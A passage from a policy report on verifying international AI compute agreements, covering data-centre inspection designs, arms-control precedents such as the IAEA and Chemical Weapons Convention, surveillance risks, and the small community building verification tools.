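A government that is unwilling to accept a domestic company's conditions might still accept a rival's inspectors. The department was objecting to a private company deciding what the military could do, whereas in a treaty the government would have negotiated the limits itself and would get the same limits on its rival in exchange. Even then, inspectors are very unlikely to get access to the classified networks.

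### Designs that ask for less trust

The simplest concession is to exclude military sites from inspection but limit their size. Breaking the example's training limit within six months takes about 1,600 chips, so an excluded site with fewer could not do it alone in that time. Inspectors could check a site's size from outside from its power use, since 1,600 H100s in 200 servers draw at most about 2 megawatts, though they would have to lower the limit as chips became more efficient. The same concession would be far too generous in an agreement limiting how much an army uses its models, because 1,600 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each could write about 550 million 500-token replies a day.

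For the sites that remain open, most current designs give the verifier fingerprints of the data instead of its contents. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop in Berkeley where about 40 researchers and company representatives mostly agreed on an outline in which the operator declares its workloads and the verifier checks them. The verifier would use separate devices that engineers can add to existing data centres, and a verification cluster that can send out very little data.

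The outline assumes that neither side trusts the other's chips. Each government can bring its own computer to the verification cluster, run the agreed test and compare the answers. If the answers match, the result can be false only if both machines are wrong in the same way. The operator also monitors everything that leaves the verifier's machine, using the same kind of optical splitter as in the gateway.

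The equipment could still make a data centre less secure. The workshop's participants discussed how to avoid giving attackers a new way in, and saw moving confidential records into the verification cluster as a key challenge. They also found a possible conflict with the rules on encrypting network traffic in the strictest proposed security standard for AI data centres. A company might therefore have to choose between the strongest protection against theft and the easiest inspection, although the participants discussed ways to avoid this.

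Reciprocity should make an agreement easier to accept. Sampling helps make inspections reciprocal, because two countries could each open 3,200 records even if one had ten times as many chips. The country with the better models would still have more to lose from a leak.

Checking can also be separate from enforcement, which is roughly how the International Atomic Energy Agency works. Its inspectors report what they find, its board of member states decides whether a country has broken its obligations, and only the UN Security Council can impose binding sanctions. For AI, this would mean that no inspection device could slow or stop a chip. The drawback is delay, since a government with allies on the deciding body might continue a violation for months. But given what China said about the H20, an agreement that required an off switch might never be signed.

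### What older inspections can teach

The closest precedent for the trusted cluster is the information barrier, a device that measures a secret object and shows only an agreed result, such as a green or red light. Nuclear laboratories developed these devices so that inspectors could confirm that a container held a warhead without learning the warhead's design. British and Norwegian researchers have jointly built and tested one.

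This precedent also shows how hard it is to build electronics that two hostile states can both trust. Specialists have tried for about three decades to do this for warhead inspections, and have succeeded only with very simple devices. Replaying M requires some of the most complicated chips in existence. The difficulty of making such chips trustworthy to both sides is the main reason for having each side bring its own machine.

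Managed access comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. A country facing a surprise inspection may cover equipment, lock away papers and let inspectors into only some rooms, but it must make every reasonable effort to answer their concerns in another way. In a data centre, the country could hide the labels on the racks and let inspectors choose servers at random. No member requested a surprise inspection in the convention's first 25 years, which weakens the precedent.

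Governments can rehearse inspections at their own sites first. Between 1988 and 1990, Britain held mock inspections at its own sensitive sites to see whether it could prove compliance without revealing secrets. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Tom Milton suggests similar trials in British data centres. Milton runs Amodo, the hardware firm building a pilot with network taps, and discloses that the company would benefit.

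Milton and Amodo also cite the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured a nuclear explosion at each other's test site. In 1974 the two countries had signed a treaty limiting the size of such tests, but it did not enter into force until 1990. Their scientists had disagreed for years over how to measure an explosion, and the joint trial gave them shared data. An AI equivalent might have each side measure the same inference cluster with its own equipment.

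The gateway on a data centre's cables resembles another Cold War arrangement. From 1988 to 2001, American inspectors stayed outside a Soviet, later Russian, missile factory and checked departing vehicles large enough to carry a missile. The comparison fails on size, because a banned missile needed a railway car and a copy of M would fit in a pocket.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 of the agency's tools with possible counterparts for AI. A public database of news, company announcements and shipping data looks the most feasible, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's consent. Voluntary reports by AI companies come next, because developers already publish some information about their models, though they could stop at any time.

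Krawec rates a full hardware inventory as having low feasibility for now. It would have to be confidential, and it needs a central body with the power to demand it. This is a problem for compute accounting, which depends on such an inventory. But her assessment concerns what is possible without a treaty, and two governments that had signed one could exchange inventories.

The International Atomic Energy Agency is a poor model for reciprocity. Its most demanding inspections apply to countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept inspections only at facilities they offer. An AI agreement modelled on this would exempt the countries with the most advanced models, the ones it most needs to include, from mandatory inspection.

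### Power over everyone's computers

If the two governments solved all these problems between themselves, they would own a system that could examine most of the world's advanced computing. Some critics would consider that system more dangerous than the violations it was meant to catch. With a small change, a classifier that counts requests about weapons could count requests about protests or a banned religion. Companies could use the cost of compliance to keep out smaller competitors, and a few powerful states could decide which other countries were allowed to use advanced computing.

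The November rule gives some support to this last worry, because one government wrote it, that government's own companies got an exemption, and countries such as Brazil became subject to licensing without an explanation. Commercial power is also at stake. Milton thinks every AI data centre might eventually contain verification equipment and that the companies supplying it could become very valuable.

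Supporters reply that going without verification could concentrate power even more. Cankaya says verification might help avert dangers including an uncontrolled race that would give the winner enormous power. Verification tools could also expose a government that used AI to identify protesters, but only if someone outside that government had the right to use the tools.

The usual safeguard is to check only narrow claims. Amodo wants the parties to agree on a small set of facts that outsiders can test, while the weights, training data and customer data stay hidden. Both sides would have to approve each test program before it ran. Joint approval protects governments from each other, but it doesn't protect citizens if both governments want to find dissidents. A treaty could reduce this risk by requiring governments to publish the facts being tested and let an independent court review any additions.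 It could also make the arrangement expire unless legislatures renewed it.

Other safeguards divide power among more parties. If the inspection body holds no keys that can stop a chip, whoever captures that body gains information but no control over the chips. Baker and colleagues apply the same logic in proposing that the operator's own chips confirm that certificates have arrived. Journalists and researchers could use Krawec's public database to question official findings. None of these measures would restrain a government that already controls its country's data centres and reads its citizens' messages without any treaty.

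### Who is building the tools

Milton estimates that about 15 engineers worldwide work full time on international verification, in fewer than a dozen projects, and that total spending on technical research in the field is below £15 million, roughly the price of 700 H100 chips. Milton made these estimates while asking for more funding, but *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) also describes the builders as a small group of engineers.

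Amodo's pilot and Lucid Computing's testbed are the most concrete projects. Milton wants the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, to review such pilots and try to disguise training as inference. He also proposes early grants and a verification team at the institute, and thinks £10 million would put Britain in the lead.

Non-profits have done much of the organising so far. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, initiated the Berkeley workshop. In May 2026 FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers in San Francisco to discuss how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them. Their summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), also carries the logo of Longview Philanthropy, which directs donors' money. There is also some government funding,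 which supports the red team that attacks Lucid's testbed.

Cankaya describes the technical demonstrations and the research community as still at an early stage, short of talent, money and coordination. Builders of network taps were still choosing between programmable network cards, which are easier to experiment with, and specialised circuits, which are more secure. Cheap, ordinary parts are enough for a useful small demonstration. Developing a system that has survived attack by a major intelligence service will take much longer, and nobody has published such a test.

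Political support grew quickly in 2026. On 28 July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Fortune (2026) explains that no company can credibly slow down alone, because less cautious rivals would overtake it. Earlier that month, the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting non-profit, had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026).

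Company leaders have made similar arguments. Milton quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as saying that a slightly slower pace would be good but would require coordination. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer more time, but that an enforceable agreement with geopolitical adversaries was very hard to reach. Verification addresses that difficulty, but both companies have a reason to keep racing until someone else builds it.

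The Berkeley participants disagreed about how much working verification tools would change. Some thought these tools would remove the most common argument for racing, which is that a rival would cheat. Others pointed out that governments currently seem to think the benefits of faster AI outweigh the risks, and expected this to continue even if verification were possible.

China has given few signals about what it would accept. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that disorderly competition in AI could become a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. But Cankaya reports that leading Chinese AI companies mostly do not publicly express serious concern about such risks, and that a Chinese research community working on treaty verification is "essentially nonexistent". A joint experiment like the one in 1988 would need Chinese engineers who had built and attacked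 their own equipment.
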